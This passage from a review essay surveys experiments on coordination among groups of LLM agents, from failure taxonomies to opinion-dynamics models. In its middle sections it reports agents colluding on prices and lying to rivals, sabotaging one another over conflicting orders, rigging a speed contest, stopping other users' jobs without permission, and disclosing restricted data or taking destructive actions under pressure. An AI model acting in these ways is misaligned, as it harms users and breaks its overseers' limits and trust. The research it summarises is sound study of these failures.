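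This behaviour depended largely on one instruction. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of runs in which Astra agents read another's note fell from 50 to 1. The agents never succeeded jointly when each had a private store. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description and obtained similar results for most of the models. But with that researcher's own tasks and wording, both Astra agents gave the correct joint answer in only 13 of 50 runs.

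The experiment shows that agents can combine their work through a channel that nobody told them was shared. However, no hierarchy formed, the task was already divided when the agents received it, and an agent that read a note may not have known who wrote it.

In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave agents a message board but did not tell them to use it. Groups of five copies of a model had to predict the outputs of hidden mathematical functions after a few test queries, and each agent's score depended only on its own predictions. The prompt mentioned the board but not the other agents. Groups of GPT-6 Astra agents posted about 35 messages per run, while groups of GPT-6 Luna agents posted none.

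Only three of the 13 models gained clearly from the board. Gemini 4 Argon gained the most, rising from 0.629 to 0.943 out of a maximum of 1. In one of its runs, an agent asked the others to hold their queries until it had screened the functions. They waited, then ran tests that complemented its own. The agent was briefly directing the others, though nobody had put it in charge. This is the clearest sign in these experiments of a chain of command forming on its own, but it comes from a single run that Eichhorn and colleagues chose as an illustration.

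SwarmWorld, an experiment by Pal, Wang and Buehler, studied larger groups over a longer period. Hundreds of identical agents built devices in a simulated world. They could see only their surroundings and what other agents had left behind. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), the agents developed into explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators. Most reuse of technology began when an agent came across an existing device rather than hearing about it from another agent. The simulator later removed the agents and tested how well the devices withstood disturbances.

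The shared societies produced a wider and more resilient range of technology than agents that searched alone, but the lone agents were still competitive at producing the single best device. Downes (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the mature society had neighbourhoods with a few local hubs and some connectors between them. A hub has many connections but need not give orders. This structure is more like Simon's nearly decomposable systems than a firm's chain of command.

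### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to give conflicting results about central control. Dochkina's coordinator did worse than agents that chose their own roles, while the orchestrators that Kim and colleagues tested did best on financial analysis and about as well as peers overall. The results differ partly because the coordinator handed out roles once, whereas the orchestrators worked in rounds and checked results before combining them.

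The results depend more on the kind of task. When the parts are separate, as in financial analysis or a search through code, several agents can work at once and the structure matters less. When each step depends on the one before, dividing the work makes the results worse under any structure. Tasks such as writing a plan or a game fall in between, because different agents can write the parts but the parts must fit together. On these tasks, agents benefit from seeing one another's finished work, and a hierarchy helps only if it passes that work on.

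Stronger models seem to make better use of freedom, as Claude did with open roles and Argon with the message board. But they also succeed more often alone, which leaves a team less to add. The placement of the strongest model also matters. In web research, Kim and colleagues found that strong sub-agents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak sub-agents under a strong one. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in office tasks, where cheap workers under an expensive orchestrator broke restrictions far more often.

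Which structure performs best also depends on how researchers measure quality. Dochkina used a model as the judge and warns that such judges may prefer longer answers. That preference could explain some of the sequential protocol's lead if its agents add to one another's text. Kim and colleagues used tasks with definite success criteria, which don't reward extra length. In SwarmWorld, the shared societies had a clear lead in the range of technology but not in the best single device.

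Token budgets can also change the outcome. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), identical agents shared a workspace without roles or an orchestrator and claimed different approaches by racing to create numbered folders. Eichhorn and colleagues report that agents instructed to share their findings through the workspace outperformed independent ones. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) reports that agents that decided for themselves when to learn from others did not outperform independent learners with the same token budget.

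### From 256 agents to thousands

Dochkina found no significant difference in quality between self-organising groups of 64 and 256 agents, which scored 0.964 and 0.967. All of these runs used one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the easiest tasks, which involve a single field and three to five steps. The scores were close to the maximum of 1, and about 45% of the agents in the largest groups were idle. Quadrupling the group multiplied the cost by 4.6. The result suggests that surplus agents do not lower quality on easy tasks, but these runs did not test hard tasks that need every agent.

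The best protocol would also be hard to scale to more agents. If each of 1,000 agents left 500 tokens of work, the last would have to wait for 999 others and read about 500,000 tokens. Dochkina suggests having agents work in batches, with each batch reading the output of earlier ones. With batches of 100, 1,000 agents would need only ten rounds, but agents in the same batch could duplicate one another's work, as agents did in the shared protocol.

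Other studies found that far smaller groups work best. In a test with up to nine agents, Kim and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that about eight agents is optimal for developing applications, but it measures tokens used per agent, not software quality.

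These optima do not rule out larger teams. Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of *n* agents takes

2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724

turns in total. For ten agents this is about 157. For 1,000 it would be about 400,000, which is impossible on a budget of 4,800 tokens for the whole team. Martin's 1,000 agents spent about 2 million output tokens each, and most of their communication went through a database, so neither the budget nor the pattern of messages resembled the experiment's. Kim and colleagues themselves leave open whether large groups would organise into hierarchies or choke on communication.

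A direct test would run 1,000 agents on the same hard task many times, with and without an orchestrator. If each attempt used as many output tokens as Martin's run, roughly 2 billion, 50 attempts with each structure would take about 200 billion, two-thirds of what OpenAI used on all its mathematical problems.

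## Experiments on how groups of agents fail to coordinate

A team can fail even when each member is able to do its own part. Researchers have reproduced several kinds of this failure, nearly all in groups of fewer than 100 agents. The causes differ, so a change that prevents one kind may have no effect on another or make it worse.

### Faulty delegation and checking

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways teams of agents fail, and later studies still use its classification as a reference. Six experts read about 150 traces, or full records of what the agents wrote and did, from teams working on programming and mathematics. The experts started without a list of faults, noted whatever went wrong, and grouped similar cases until they found no new kinds of failure in further traces.

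Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This process produced 14 kinds of failure in three classes. A language model, OpenAI's o1, then applied the labels to 1,642 traces from seven systems. In a comparison with the experts, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct.

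| Class | Share of recorded failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating a finished step (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), departing from the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting away from the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Checking | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

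"Misalignment" here means that the agents fail to coordinate with one another, not that they have harmful aims. In one case, the agent responsible for a phone app did not tell its supervisor the required username format, the supervisor did not ask, and repeated logins failed. In an example of poor checking, a chess program passed review because its code compiled. No agent had tested it against the rules of chess, and it was unusable.

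*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the count, which used just over 200 traces and put the three shares at about 42%, 37% and 21%. The classes ranked in the same order in the larger sample. The shares show how the recorded failures divide, not how often teams fail. The seven systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, and the tasks differed from system to system. Several of the most common failures, such as repeating a finished step, can also happen to an agent working alone, so the count does not measure how much teamwork adds to failure.

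Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures, because many come from how people organise the team. They tested this on ChatDev, which imitates a software company with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. They kept the same underlying model and changed the organisation. Giving the chief executive the final decision raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%, though many tasks still failed. The structure of a team also affects which failures occur. MetaGPT, which passes work along like an assembly line, had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two classes but 1.56 times as many in checking.

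The traces came mainly from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models that are now old, but later studies describe similar failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two among agents estimating probabilities. In one, criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, agents late in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence. In the 2026 experiment by Xu and colleagues, orchestrators also departed from the task's requirements, often dropping a user's restriction when they delegated.

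Some failures depend on how the team shares information. The teams in the 2025 study shared an orchestrator and a workspace, whereas *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private. When each agent holds its own context, repeated steps and lost conversation history do not arise in the same form. Failing to ask for clarification becomes a more serious problem, and new failures appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability a task needs.

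Neither study gives shares that would show whether the old failures have become rarer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies breakdowns in discussions between agents, but it cannot show this either because it analyses only discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

### Agents that see only their neighbours

In a large hierarchy, most agents communicate with only a few others. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a whole network can coordinate under this restriction. Each agent could write only to its neighbours. All the agents wrote at the same time and read their messages in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, every agent gave a final answer.

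One task was to elect a leader. If five agents are linked in a line, news from one end takes four rounds to reach the other. The agents could decide that whoever comes first in the alphabet will lead, and keep passing on the earliest name they have heard, but they would first have to agree on this rule through the same slow channel. Grötschla and colleagues allowed 2*D* + 1 rounds, where *D* is the number of links between the two agents furthest apart, so the line would get nine rounds.

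A network succeeded only if all its agents' answers fitted together. The table shows, for three of the ten models, the share of networks of 4 to 16 agents that succeeded.

| Task | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on 0 or 1 | 69% | 100% | 99% |
| Elect exactly one leader | 19% | 96% | 89% |
| Form pairs | 18% | 55% | 75% |
| Join a different group from every neighbour | 14% | 58% | 62% |
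| Choose coordinators so that every link includes one, with none to spare | 8% | 40% | 73% |

Agreeing on a number may have been easiest because copies of one model tend to make the same choice. The other tasks require some agents to choose differently from others. The leader election results show that even these early models could set up a simple hierarchy when the prompt asked for one, but not that they would appoint a leader without being asked or follow the one they had chosen.

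Grötschla and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheaper model, in networks of 20 to 100 agents, and success fell steadily to almost zero as the networks grew. The strict scoring explains some of this decline. If each agent independently had a 95% chance of giving a suitable answer, a network of 16 would succeed 44% of the time and a network of 100 only 0.6% of the time. Most agents in a failed network may therefore have given suitable answers, but in practice a single mistake can be serious, for example if two agents both believe they are in charge.

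The transcripts show two common causes of failure. First, some agents settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, or followed one without telling their neighbours. Second, agents generally believed what their neighbours told them, so a mistaken idea about the shape of the network could spread unchallenged. But agents sometimes noticed a conflict between two others and helped them resolve it.

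### Identical choices

Copies of one model can also interfere with each other by making the same choices. In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at once, and 18 of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the program, the name "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, more than half of the agents built either a program that draws images by simulating rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into the same failures, even though they could talk to one another.

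The same tendency that produces duplicate names can also overwhelm a shared resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They soon set up programs that requested a place as often as 30 times a second, which might have helped a single agent but failed when they all did it. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500.

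These agents did not copy one another. Their similarity was enough to cause the failure, because it led them to seek the same thing at the same time. Similarity of this kind also makes a vote less informative, as the formula for correlated errors shows. Anthropic saw a comparable failure in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does so. The agents could communicate, but they settled on the same strategy, betrayed one another simultaneously and lowered their own rewards.

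Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different models. However, an orchestrator that starts hundreds of sub-agents with nearly the same prompt would recreate the experiment's conditions. One remedy is a forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing a resource, although Anthropic notes that this depends on their prompts and on how readily the model cooperates. Software can also enforce a rule directly, as it did when Carlini's agents claimed their tasks.

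### Missing facts and false reports

Groups can make a bad decision even when their members together have all the facts they need. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, which Anthropic adapted for groups of four agents. Suppose the agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same few points in favour of the first candidate, and each also knows something different that favours the second. The second candidate is better, but the agents can discover this only if they share what each of them alone knows and give it enough weight.

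The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes with each model, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, but only 17–36% of the time in groups of the other models. The other models did worse than chance because the facts that every agent knew favoured the worse option. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly 100% of the time.

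The groups therefore failed to combine their information, although each agent could have reasoned correctly from the combined facts. Anthropic compares this to human groups, whose members often don't mention a fact that only they know, or don't press it once the others seem to agree. The same could happen in a hierarchy if sub-agents report only their conclusions. An orchestrator that received four recommendations for the first candidate would have no reason to suspect that the combined evidence favoured the second.

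Cemri and colleagues classed 0.85% of failures as withholding information and 1.9% as ignoring another agent's input. These low figures do not contradict Anthropic's result, because most of the teams Cemri and colleagues studied were writing programs or solving mathematics problems, whereas Anthropic divided the facts among the agents so that success depended on sharing them.

Anthropic also tested the opposite problem, in which an agent trusts others too much. A listener had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only the reports of four scouts. Each scout described part of the situation, and their reports overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. Nobody had warned the listener that a scout might lie, but it could detect the liar by noticing contradictions.

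As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the results of an ideal listener that knew which scouts to believe. The scouts were scripts, not agents, so the experiment measures how one agent judges its sources rather than how a group behaves. It is still relevant to an orchestrator, which often knows about the work only through its sub-agents' reports.

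These two problems need opposite remedies. Telling agents to be more sceptical might protect the listener from the liar, but it could also lead a group to dismiss the one agent that has the decisive fact. Anthropic notes that people vary how much they trust. Courts, for example, give less weight to witnesses with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Agents mostly lack such institutions and usually have no reputation to lose.

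### Collusion between sellers

Agents sometimes coordinate when they should compete, as they did in Anthropic's pricing game. This was a Bertrand game, in which sellers offer the same product and each sets its own price. If buyers choose the cheapest offer, sellers should undercut one another until the price is barely above the wholesale cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Removing the channel did not end the collusion, because the agents could still use a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, since competition can also drive sellers to the same price, but collusion keeps that price well above cost.

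Cutting off messages is therefore not a reliable defence if agents can observe each other's actions. It would also remove the kind of forum that Anthropic suggests for overcrowded job queues.

Training can make collusion more likely. Anderson describes Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending businesses. In it, Claude lied to other agents and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. Anderson warns that training for teamwork could cause a similar problem, because agents that learn to defer to a group may also follow it into collusion.

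### Conflicting orders

Agents may also have goals that cannot all be met. Anthropic created such a conflict after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They became increasingly aggressive in sabotaging one another's work and protecting their own. No one had told them to do this. Each had an ordinary programming task, and the harmful behaviour developed because the tasks conflicted.

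Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all of them agreed to a truce, or the conflict remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. The conflicts between Opus 4.8 agents and between Mythos agents mostly ended within two hours.

The agents that made peace had usually realised that the others were following different instructions and were not hostile. They repaired the damage, explained the conflict in notes that sometimes included an apology, and asked for a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to find the fastest version of the program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures of speed that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the tasks their users had set.

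A truce is thus not necessarily good for the users. The final outcomes also don't show that in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force and only later reversed what it had done. An overseer with authority over all three agents could have noticed the contradictory orders at the start. But even in a large hierarchy, two branches could receive incompatible instructions without any agent comparing them.

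### One agent for each user

A milder conflict arises when agents serve different people who share something. Paliskara and colleagues point out that several people's agents can already add items to one DoorDash food order. They compared a team with one agent per user to a single agent that served all the users, testing five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on 77 scenarios in four settings.

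The single agent did better in all four settings. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in the team could message one another.

| What the users shared | Team | Single agent | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | 81% of the best possible value | 92% | Knowing the manager's priorities |
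| A clinic's calendar | 70.5% of urgent cases handled properly | 84.3% | Firmer instructions about booking |
| A group order or booking | Met one user's special request about half as often as the single agent | – | Having to read all messages before ordering |

In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs to run overnight, but their shared token budget could not cover every job. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, and only 100 million were available. The agents had to work out from the researchers' requests which jobs mattered most.

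Many agents in the larger groups did nothing. The share that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, whereas Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a measure of total value can reward behaviour that the affected users would object to.

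Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others, which made the team a hierarchy with a depth of 1. In some versions, only the lead could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Both kinds of lead improved the results of the Claude teams at every size. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not.

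Results from the queue for merging code suggest why this worked. A team with a lead reached 97% of the best possible value when all its agents knew the release manager's priorities and the lead dropped the least important change. But Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a lead, as did Sonnet 5 agents that were also told to drop the least important change. In this setting, the teams had lacked a common order of priorities, and a lead was only one way to supply one.

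At the clinic, each caller had an agent, for a total of 17 to 52 agents. The calendar was full, so an urgent patient could be seen in time only if an agent moved a routine patient to another slot. Teams particularly struggled when the facts about an urgent case arrived over several calls. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they handled 56.9% of these cases properly, compared with 92.6% for the single agent.

Opus 5 teams had a success rate of 81.0% when they could not send messages but could still read shared notes about patients, compared with 69.5% when they could send messages. In 80% of the cases with scattered information that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The agents often offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when they were told not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act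 on information from other callers, and to book before the call ended. The single agent had reached 84.3% without these instructions.

The group orders failed for a more mechanical reason, as the agent placing the order often lacked a user's request, such as to order only a side dish. The agent had been sent the request in 94–99% of completed runs, but the message was in its context window when it placed the order in only 47–67%. The order respected the request 56–68% of the time when the message was there, compared with 19–36% when it was missing. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs with Claude models, according to an AI judge whose ratings the researchers did not check against human ones.

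Putting a lead in charge of placing the order hardly helped. In repeats of runs that Opus 5 teams had failed, the teams respected the request 47.4% of the time with a lead and 45.5% with no change. A lead can set priorities, but it can overlook an unread message as easily as any other agent. Blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages raised the rate to 73.1%. For Sonnet 5, the same block raised it from 30.3% to 62.3%.

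### Pressure from superiors and peers

A lead improves a team only if its instructions are good. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a supervisor encourages harmful shortcuts. Using six models, they placed an agent in 210 simulated work tasks under 16 sets of conditions, which varied the supervisor's behaviour, what the other agents encouraged, and the contents of the agent's long-term memory. They measured whether the agent disclosed information without permission, carried out a destructive operation or did its work badly.

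A supportive supervisor told the agent to follow procedures and choose reversible actions. A harmful one pressed for quick results and asked it to skip approval, reveal restricted material or carry out risky operations. Replacing the supportive supervisor with the harmful one raised the rate of unauthorised disclosure by 46.8 percentage points and the rate of destructive operations by 45.9. All six models changed in the same direction.

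Peers had a comparable influence. When other agents encouraged shortcuts instead of warning against them, destructive operations rose by 47.5 percentage points and unauthorised disclosure by 21.4. Careful peers were a weak safeguard against a harmful supervisor. They reduced disclosure by only 6.3 points and destructive operations by 8.8, and not with every model.

Agents disclosed information without permission in 16.5% of cases with no harmful influence, but more often with two harmful influences (60.1%) than with all three (50.3%). Luo and colleagues suggest that once most of the context encourages the same behaviour, a further message adds little or even conflicts with the rest, but they did not test this explanation.

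The supervisor played the human user and only the worker could use tools, so these results do not yet show how authority works between agents. Some of the effect is simply the worker doing what it was told, because the harmful supervisor directly requested the forbidden actions. The experiment cannot show whether an agent would obey an orchestrator to the same extent, or whether bad orders would grow worse as they passed through several levels.

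### Whether stronger models coordinate better

Some of these failures shrink as models improve. Mythos 5 did far better than the other models on the hidden-profile task, resisted the lying scout and nearly always reached a truce.

In the clinic experiment, when each urgent caller gave all the facts at once, Sonnet 5 teams handled 85.2% of cases properly, while teams of the more capable Opus 5 handled only 71.1%. The Opus 5 agents wrongly put routine patients ahead of urgent ones, searching further ahead in the calendar and finding the urgent patient an appointment that was too late.

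Stronger models improved the results of single agents as well as teams. With the shared computing budget, Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value, about the same as the 32% that one Sonnet 5 agent achieved for all the users, but less than half of the 64% that a single Opus 5 agent achieved.

More capable agents can also make a conflict more dangerous before it ends. Anthropic found that Mythos models often defeated the other agents by force before making peace, and concluded that agents better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action sooner. A truce two hours later would help little if the damage could not be undone. Anthropic does not expect greater intelligence, or training each agent to behave well on its own, to automatically produce good coordination.

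These experiments don't show how the failures would develop in a hierarchy of thousands of agents. The conflict over programming languages involved three agents, the hidden-profile task four, the pricing game at most eight and the clinic at most 52. The only test with 100 agents used a cheap model from early 2025. Falling participation and the results of *AgentsNet* suggest that some problems get worse with size, but Martin's team of 1,000 agents finished its proof. That team had a lead, a shared database and automatic checks, which most of the groups in these experiments lacked.

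Larger experiments are expensive. Paliskara and colleagues calculate that running 74 of their scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens. Companies also rarely test groups of agents before releasing a model. They describe a new model's abilities and risks in a document called a system card. Anderson found in August 2026 that Vending Bench Arena was the only test of several agents in any system card, apart from some basic tests of Opus 5.

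## Population studies and attempts to predict collective behaviour

Companies rarely test large groups of agents, so it would help if they could predict a group's behaviour from tests of a single agent. This is difficult with people, who may act differently in a laboratory than elsewhere. Language models are easier to study this way. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a researcher can describe a social situation in a prompt and repeat the question as often as necessary, and that a model given the same prompt within a group will behave as it did in the test. Several research teams have used this method to explain how hundreds or thousands of agents behave, mostly in very simple games.

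### Four kinds of prediction

A company might want to predict a group's average performance, which Kim and colleagues attempted with their formula for choosing a team's structure. It might also want to know whether the agents will agree on something, such as a file format. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this question in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026.

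Knowing that agents will agree is not enough to predict which option they will choose. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) examined that choice. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tested how it depends on the number of agents.

Rare harmful events are the hardest to predict because they may not occur even in many trials. If a group does nothing harmful in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of harmful events could still be 0.3%, since a group with that rate would get the same result about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 3,000 harmful events. None of these population studies estimates such a rate, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 surprised even its investigators.

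### The naming game

In the naming game, pairs of agents try to choose the same name without consulting each other. Ashery and colleagues usually ran it with 24 copies of one model and ten letters as the possible names. At each turn, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each then learns what the other chose. An agent's prompt includes a record of its last five turns but does not mention a larger group. Points depend only on agreement within each pair, not across the group.

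The group nevertheless settles on a single letter. The first choices are close to random, so few pairs match. In a version with two letters, an agent that had matched on its first turn repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed switched 97.3% of the time. If one letter happens to get slightly ahead, agents that use it match more often and keep it, while agents that use another letter fail when they meet them and switch to it. With three of the four models, groups agreed within about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 took about as many rounds as groups of 24.

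Every letter was equally useful, yet agents settled on some much more often than others, even when they showed no preference on their first turn. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues recorded how a Llama 3.1 agent chose between Q and M after different histories. It chose M 50.8% of the time on its first turn and 48.7% on its second, neither significantly different from half, but 56.3% on its third.

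The difference comes from how the model reacts to certain histories. An agent that had chosen Q and then M, while its partner chose the other letter each time, chose M on its next turn 54.9% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, an agent with the opposite history, M and then Q, would choose Q equally often, but it did so only 15.2% of the time. Agents with some experience therefore favour M, and agents that meet them come to favour it too. The bias exists in single agents, but a test that gives them no history cannot detect it.

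A few stubborn agents can overturn a settled convention. Ashery and colleagues started with groups that had agreed on one letter, then added agents that always chose the other. With too few stubborn agents, the group remained mixed, but above a threshold the whole group switched. The threshold ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any stubborn agents. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

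Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the naming-game results look the same as they would if the models had learned about the game from their training data. The naming-game researchers answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that recognising a game does not prove that a model ignores what happens during play, and that the group bias varies from model to model, which is hard to explain by memory alone. The dispute matters mainly for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, where agents would have nothing to remember, because a forecast for the same game can be accurate whatever the source of the behaviour.

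### The majority force

De Marzo and colleagues removed memory and rewards. Each agent begins with one of two meaningless opinions, such as "k" or "z". The software repeatedly picks one agent at random and gives it a list of every other agent's opinion. That agent then replies with the opinion it will support. The prompt does not instruct agents to agree. The software regularly swaps the two labels, because models tend to choose one more often than the other.

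Let *m* be the present majority, which is the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 when the group is evenly split, and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion approximately followed the formula

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(*bm*)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number *b* is the "majority force". At *b* = 0, agents choose at random, and the larger *b* is, the more reliably they follow the majority.

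An agent's probability of choosing the first opinion minus its probability of choosing the second is therefore tanh(*bm*). Physicists use the same formula in a simple model of a magnet, in which atoms tend to point the same way.

Suppose 60% of the group holds the first opinion, so *m* = 0.2. If *b* = 1.5, an agent that reconsiders has a 65% chance of choosing that opinion, so the majority tends to grow. If *b* = 0.8, the chance is 58%, which is below the current 60%, so the majority tends to shrink.

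The group settles where the average lean equals the present majority:

*m* = tanh(*bm*).

When *b* is below 1, the only solution is *m* = 0, and no lasting majority forms. At *b* = 1.5, *m* moves away from 0 and settles near 0.86 or −0.86. Starting from *m* = 0.1, applying the formula repeatedly gives 0.15, 0.22, 0.32, 0.44 and eventually 0.86, when 93% of the agents agree. If the group starts evenly split, which opinion wins depends on chance.

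Complete agreement requires a stronger force. In a unanimous group, an agent that reconsiders dissents with probability of about *e*^(−2*b*). A group of *N* agents stays close to unanimous only if *N* times this probability is below about 1, so *b* must exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is 2.0 for 50 agents, 3.5 for 1,000 and 4.6 for 10,000.

In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed completely in all 20 simulations, while those running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. With most models, agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as groups became large. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group able to agree had about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tendency was still well above the level needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size they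 tested. More capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups.

The researchers also simulated what might happen when a group cannot agree. They divided 150 Llama agents by opinion, then kept dividing each part the same way until the parts were small enough to stay united. One of the stable groups had 25 members. The large group broke into smaller ones, but no agent gained authority over another.

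A single measured number thus predicts whether a group will agree and roughly how long it will take. However, the theory does not provide this number, so researchers have to measure it again for each model and group size. The evidence for the largest groups is also limited, since GPT-4 Turbo's agreement time at 1,000 agents comes from one run. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports De Marzo's caution that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

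### Groups that get stuck

Real options are rarely interchangeable, so in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) added a bias *h* towards one opinion, which changes an agent's lean to tanh(*b*(*m* + *h*)). They measured *b* and *h* for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from tea versus coffee to gun control.

When the majority force is strong and the bias weak, a group can remain stuck on the opinion that its members favour less. According to the theory, this can happen if *b* is above 1 and the bias, ignoring its sign, is smaller than

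√(1 − 1/*b*) − (1/*b*) artanh √(1 − 1/*b*),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At *b* = 2, the limit is 0.27. Agents with a bias just under this limit would choose the favoured opinion about 74% of the time in an evenly split group. The same agents could still remain stuck on the other opinion once nearly everyone held it.

Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently settled on self-identification. When 90% of the agents began with biological sex classification, virtually every group stayed with it. When 70% did, the outcome varied from run to run. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model always returned to renewable energy.

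The formula predicts that groups can get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini 2.5 model and 30% with GPT-5 Mini. The researchers tested this on 20 random pairs per model, starting groups with 95% of the agents holding the less favoured opinion. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs on which groups stayed stuck from those on which they recovered.

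Temporary pressure can therefore have a lasting effect. In the debate about gender, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary Gemma agents and later left, but the ordinary agents kept the opinion the stubborn ones had promoted. In the debate about energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The theory also predicted how many stubborn agents it would take to tip a group, and in some cases fewer than 10% were enough.

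De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group "misaligned" because it goes against the preference it would show from an even start. Such a group may not have done anything harmful, and people disagree about the right answer to many of these questions.

### How group size changes the outcome

Flint and colleagues returned to the naming game, using a version with two words. An agent that remembers up to five turns can have 1,365 possible histories. For each history, they extracted the model's probability of choosing each word. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups far larger than was practical to run directly, and confirmed that the simulations closely matched direct runs of the models.

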